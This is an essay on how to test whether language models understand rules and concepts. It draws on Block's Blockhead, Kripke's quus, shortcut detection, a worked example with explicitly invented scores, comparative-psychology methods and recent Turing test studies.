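In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that can converse for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers record every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say at each point. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. After the person replies, it does the same with all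 three lines so far, and so on. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are always sensible.

Block argues against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Blockhead has that capacity, so Block concludes that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its responses. He compares a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, we can learn nothing about his chess ability from his brilliant games. Block doesn't think an intelligent being has to work as we do. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they turned out to think by very different mechanisms.

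The obvious objection is that nobody could build Blockhead. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, with 100 sentences in an hour's conversation:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

That is more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Someone could amend the claim to exclude systems that need impossibly long lists, but this would concede his point, because the claim would then set a condition on what happens inside the system.

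Block's reply works against a behavioural definition but does little to weaken behaviour as evidence. If no real system can store a reply to everything, one that keeps answering new questions well must be doing more than retrieving stored replies. Millière and Buckner note that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that they can memorise only so much and demonstrably produce new text.

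A more realistic worry is a hybrid Block mentions, which combines a modest stock of recorded conversations with tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The hybrid wouldn't have to be impossibly large, and it might converse as well as people who are bored or distracted. A language model could likewise answer some questions from memory and others by shortcuts.

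### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a different problem. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit quus as well as plus. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She might say she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so we can use her disposition to predict her answer but not to establish what she ought to answer.

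This problem applies equally to people, since a pupil's hundred correct sums fit as many rules as a model's do. In practice, though, teachers don't worry about quus, because people who learn to add small numbers nearly always add larger ones in the same way. We know much less about how a network will handle numbers it hasn't been tested on. The small "clock" network that Nanda and colleagues trained agrees with ordinary addition as long as the total is below 113, then starts again from 0. Someone who tested it only on small numbers would conclude that it had learned ordinary addition.

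Researchers can look inside the network and see that it does clock sums by rotations around a circle, which lets them predict its answers to sums that nobody has tried. This doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, because the mechanism doesn't determine which answers would be mistakes. We also need a standard of error, which the network's training on clock sums plausibly provides.

If a system gets 100 randomly chosen cases right, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 3 per cent, because a system with a 3 per cent error rate would get all 100 right only about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But we can't infer from this how it would do on other sorts of case, such as sums with larger numbers. Testers therefore have to think of rival rules the system might be following and choose cases where those rules give different answers.

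### Four explanations of a good answer

When a model correctly says that an argument begs the question, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Stored text: the model reproduces an answer from its training data.
- A shortcut: the model responds to a surface cue that usually goes with the right answer.
- Separate abilities: the model has learned to state the rule and to sort cases, but neither ability depends on the other.
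- One rule throughout: the same grasp of the rule produces the model's definitions, verdicts and corrections.

These explanations lead us to expect different results:

| Test | Stored text | Shortcut | Separate abilities | One rule throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | Right | Mostly right | Mostly right | Right |
| New cases | Near chance | Right if the cue fits | As good as the sorting ability | Mostly right |
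| Cases where cue and property part | Near chance | Mostly wrong | As good as the sorting ability | Mostly right |
| Stating the rule | Right if a definition is stored | Often wrong, or names the cue | Right, even if the sorting is poor | Right, or wrong in the same way as the sorting |
| Repairing a faulty case | Fails unless the repair is stored | Changes the cue | May break the stated rule | Changes the property |
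| Intervening on the internal state | No state for the rule to change | Changing the state for the cue changes the answers | Changes the statement or the sorting, but not both | Changes both together |

More than one explanation may fit a single model. Millière and Buckner report a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues suggesting that language models can form a mechanism for syllogisms that works whatever the sentences are about. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this mechanism, especially when logic and belief conflict. Such a model would seem to follow a rule with neutral sentences and to take shortcuts with controversial ones. Testers should therefore ask which cases each explanation fits.

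### A worked test

Suppose we call a gift "morvish" if the giver will use it more than the receiver will. We don't tell the system this definition, but we show it ten labelled examples. Five are morvish, such as a set of golf clubs that a golfer gives his wife, who doesn't play. Four of the morvish gifts are sports equipment, so the system might use sport as a cue. Sport doesn't explain all the labels, though, because the fifth morvish gift is a record player and one of the non-morvish gifts is a tennis racket.

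The system then sorts 100 new cases, half of them morvish. The cue and the property agree in 50 cases and disagree in the other 50, such as when a man gives his sister, a keen cyclist, a bicycle pump, or an opera lover gives her deaf uncle a pair of concert tickets that she'll use with a friend. The system also states the rule in ten separate conversations and changes one detail in each of 20 cases to make the gift morvish.

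All the numbers below are invented, including the four systems:

| Imaginary system | Ten examples, shown again | 50 cases where cue and property agree | 50 cases where they part | All 100 new cases | Correct rule, out of 10 | Correct repairs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 10 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Cue-follower | 8 | 48 | 3 | 51 | 0 | 2 |
| Divided system | 9 | 40 | 31 | 71 | 10 | 11 |
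| Single-rule system | 10 | 47 | 46 | 93 | 10 | 18 |

The memoriser and the cue-follower have almost the same total for different reasons. The memoriser is guessing, while the cue-follower gets 47 of the 50 misleading cases wrong, too many to be explained by guessing. The cue-follower's repairs have the same fault. If a bedridden man gives his niece a saucepan, it replaces the saucepan with a football, which he won't use either. A system that has the rule might choose a bed tray instead.

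The cue-follower does badly overall only because the cue is wrong in half the cases. If the cue had fitted 90 of the 100 cases, as could easily happen in an unbalanced test, the cue-follower would have scored about 87 and the divided system about 78. We would then have ranked a system with no grasp of the concept above one that can at least state it.

The divided system always states the rule correctly but sorts only 71 of the 100 cases correctly. It makes 19 mistakes in the half of the test where the sport cue misleads and 10 in the half where it doesn't. A person who knows the rule also makes careless mistakes, but these should be about equally common in both halves. Sport therefore seems to influence the system's sorting, although its stated rule never mentions sport. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so we'd want more cases before relying on it.

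The hardest systems to tell apart are the single-rule system and a divided system that is good at both sorting and stating the rule. If the divided system sorted as well as it stated the rule, the two systems could have identical scores on both tasks. We couldn't then infer from correct answers whether one ability depends on the other, so we have to look at what happens when the rule changes.

One way to do this is to use an ambiguity in the examples. In every case so far, the person who will use the gift more could also be the person who wanted it more. We could prepare 40 new sets of examples that fit both rules. For each set, the system states the rule in one conversation and sorts cases that separate using from wanting in another. Suppose it states the rule about use for 24 sets and the rule about wanting for 16. If the same grasp of the rule produces both results, the sorting should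 match the statement for nearly all 40 sets. If the two abilities are independent and the system also sorts by use 60 per cent of the time, they should match for about 21, because

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Even 40 matches wouldn't be conclusive, because a set of examples that focuses on people's wishes might push two separate abilities in the same direction. Better evidence would come from changing the internal state that seems to encode the rule, then checking whether the model's statement of the rule and its sorting change together. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's internal state, Claude described the passage as French but kept writing in Spanish, as we'd expect if describing a language and writing in it were separate abilities.

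Looking inside a model may also reveal that it has no single rule. Millière and Buckner cite later work on Othello-GPT suggesting that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right. Othello-GPT still almost seems to have a single rule, because changing its internal board changes its moves accordingly. If a collection of heuristics covers enough cases, it becomes unclear how it differs from an untidy grasp of one rule.

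### Methods from animal and child psychology

Psychologists who study animals and young children can't ask them how they reached an answer, so they have developed ways to rule out misleading explanations. In the early twentieth century, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Hans was responding to small movements that people made unknowingly. A prompt can also give away the answer, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggestion to find a cosine.

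Testers can avoid some of these problems by writing new cases after the model's training has ended. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports evidence that GPT-4's training data contained solutions to problems from a programming contest, and that the model did much worse on problems outside that data. Searching the training data for copies isn't enough, because the search can miss paraphrases. An invented concept such as "morvish" makes copying less likely, but the structure of the cases may still be familiar. Testers also have to keep the cases private and switch off web search, or the model may find them online.

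Researchers should also give the same cases to people who have learned the concept from the same examples. Otherwise we can't tell whether a mistake is peculiar to models. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Lampinen and colleagues tested models on logical problems. Like people, the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the valid one. They were less confident on the problems that took people longer. Without the comparison, we could easily have taken these errors as a sign that models don't reason at all. Matching a human score still wouldn't establish that a model has the same capacity, because models may misread a concept in ways that people don't. Results on cases where only the cue or only the property is present therefore matter more than the total score.

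Comparisons between people and models also require equal conditions. In a paper inspired by comparative psychology, Andrew Lampinen re-examined a finding that models handle deeply nested sentences less reliably than people. The people had received instructions and training, but the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, they did better than the people had. In the morvish test, people and models should therefore get the same examples and the same chance to write notes.

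The same instructions can be easy for a person to follow but awkward for a model, or the reverse. Millière and Buckner point to work by Hu and Frank (2024) on how the extra demands of a task can hide what smaller models can do. A fair test would include an easier format, so that a model that understands morvish gifts but struggles with the original format can show that understanding.

Developmental psychologists also study how an ability arises. Researchers can do this more thoroughly with small models than with children, because they can control everything the models read. Millière and Buckner describe experiments that test whether a network can learn a grammatical construction from indirect evidence alone. They also discuss a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues trained a network to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, such as working out *a* when *a* = *b* and *b* = 7. The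 network began with shallow heuristics and later developed a general mechanism that worked for any variables and values. Researchers who tested it only early in training would have underestimated what it could learn. The result doesn't show that large chatbots develop in the same way.

Because chance affects a model's output, testers should run each case several times, in fresh conversations and with the options in different orders, and report how often the model gets each case right. Ten runs of 100 cases produce 1,000 answers but cover only 100 cases, so the extra runs aren't evidence of how the model would do on cases we left out.

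The scoring shouldn't depend on the model under test, because a model that misunderstands a concept may mark its own misunderstanding as correct. For the morvish test, several people could work out the answers in advance and drop any case they disagree about. Others could mark the stated rules and repairs without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

### What short Turing tests measure

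In the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that the Turing test is a family of tests with different rules and judges, not a single test. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that when Turing wrote of a machine fooling 30 per cent of judges in five minutes, he was making a prediction about machines around the year 2000. He didn't offer the figures as a pass mark, though people often treat them as one.

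The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) ran conversations of this kind with nearly 500 people in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, or for 15 in a separate replication. When prompted to play a particular human character, GPT-4.5 passed as the human 73 per cent of the time. LLaMa-3.1-405B did so 56 per cent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass, in a smaller test in Finnish with 36 participants.

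These results show that models can produce convincingly human conversation, but they are much weaker evidence about the other capacities. Without the prompt to play a character, GPT-4.5 was judged human only 36 per cent of the time, with the same weights. GPT-4o got 21 per cent and ELIZA, a program that looks for keywords, got 23 per cent. GPT-4o can do many things that ELIZA can't, so a test on which they score alike can't be measuring those things. Bergen says that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

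An earlier two-party experiment supports the same conclusion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that judges identified GPT-4 as human 54 per cent of the time and real people as human 67 per cent of the time. The judges' reasons had more to do with style and social or emotional factors than with traditional notions of intelligence. Block had already noted that judges may reject an intelligent machine because of its mechanical style, or accept a simple program. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, a simple chatbot.

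A longer and less friendly conversation could test more. Rapaport borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and recalls that Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a candidate understands something or has only "learnt it parrot fashion". A judge who taught both parties what a morvish gift is, then asked them to sort and repair new examples, would test far more than fluency. But if a model did this better than most people, the judge might recognise it as the machine, and it would then fail the Turing test.

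### If understanding requires consciousness

Someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience could accept all these results and still deny that a model understands anything. The single-rule system could sort, explain and repair morvish gifts without experiencing anything. A better score or a successful intervention wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both concern what the system does and how. The tests could still show such a critic which systems discriminate morvish gifts and which only follow a cue, since a thermostat can discriminate without being conscious.

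To settle whether a model understands in this demanding sense, we would need a theory of what consciousness requires. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but the reasons differ. Some think consciousness depends on the processes of a living body, in which case a better program alone would not make a computer conscious. Others think current models lack features, such as feedback loops, that engineers could add.

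Public opinion can't replace such a theory. In a survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more. Frequent users see more of what a chatbot says, but that doesn't show them whether it has any conscious experience.
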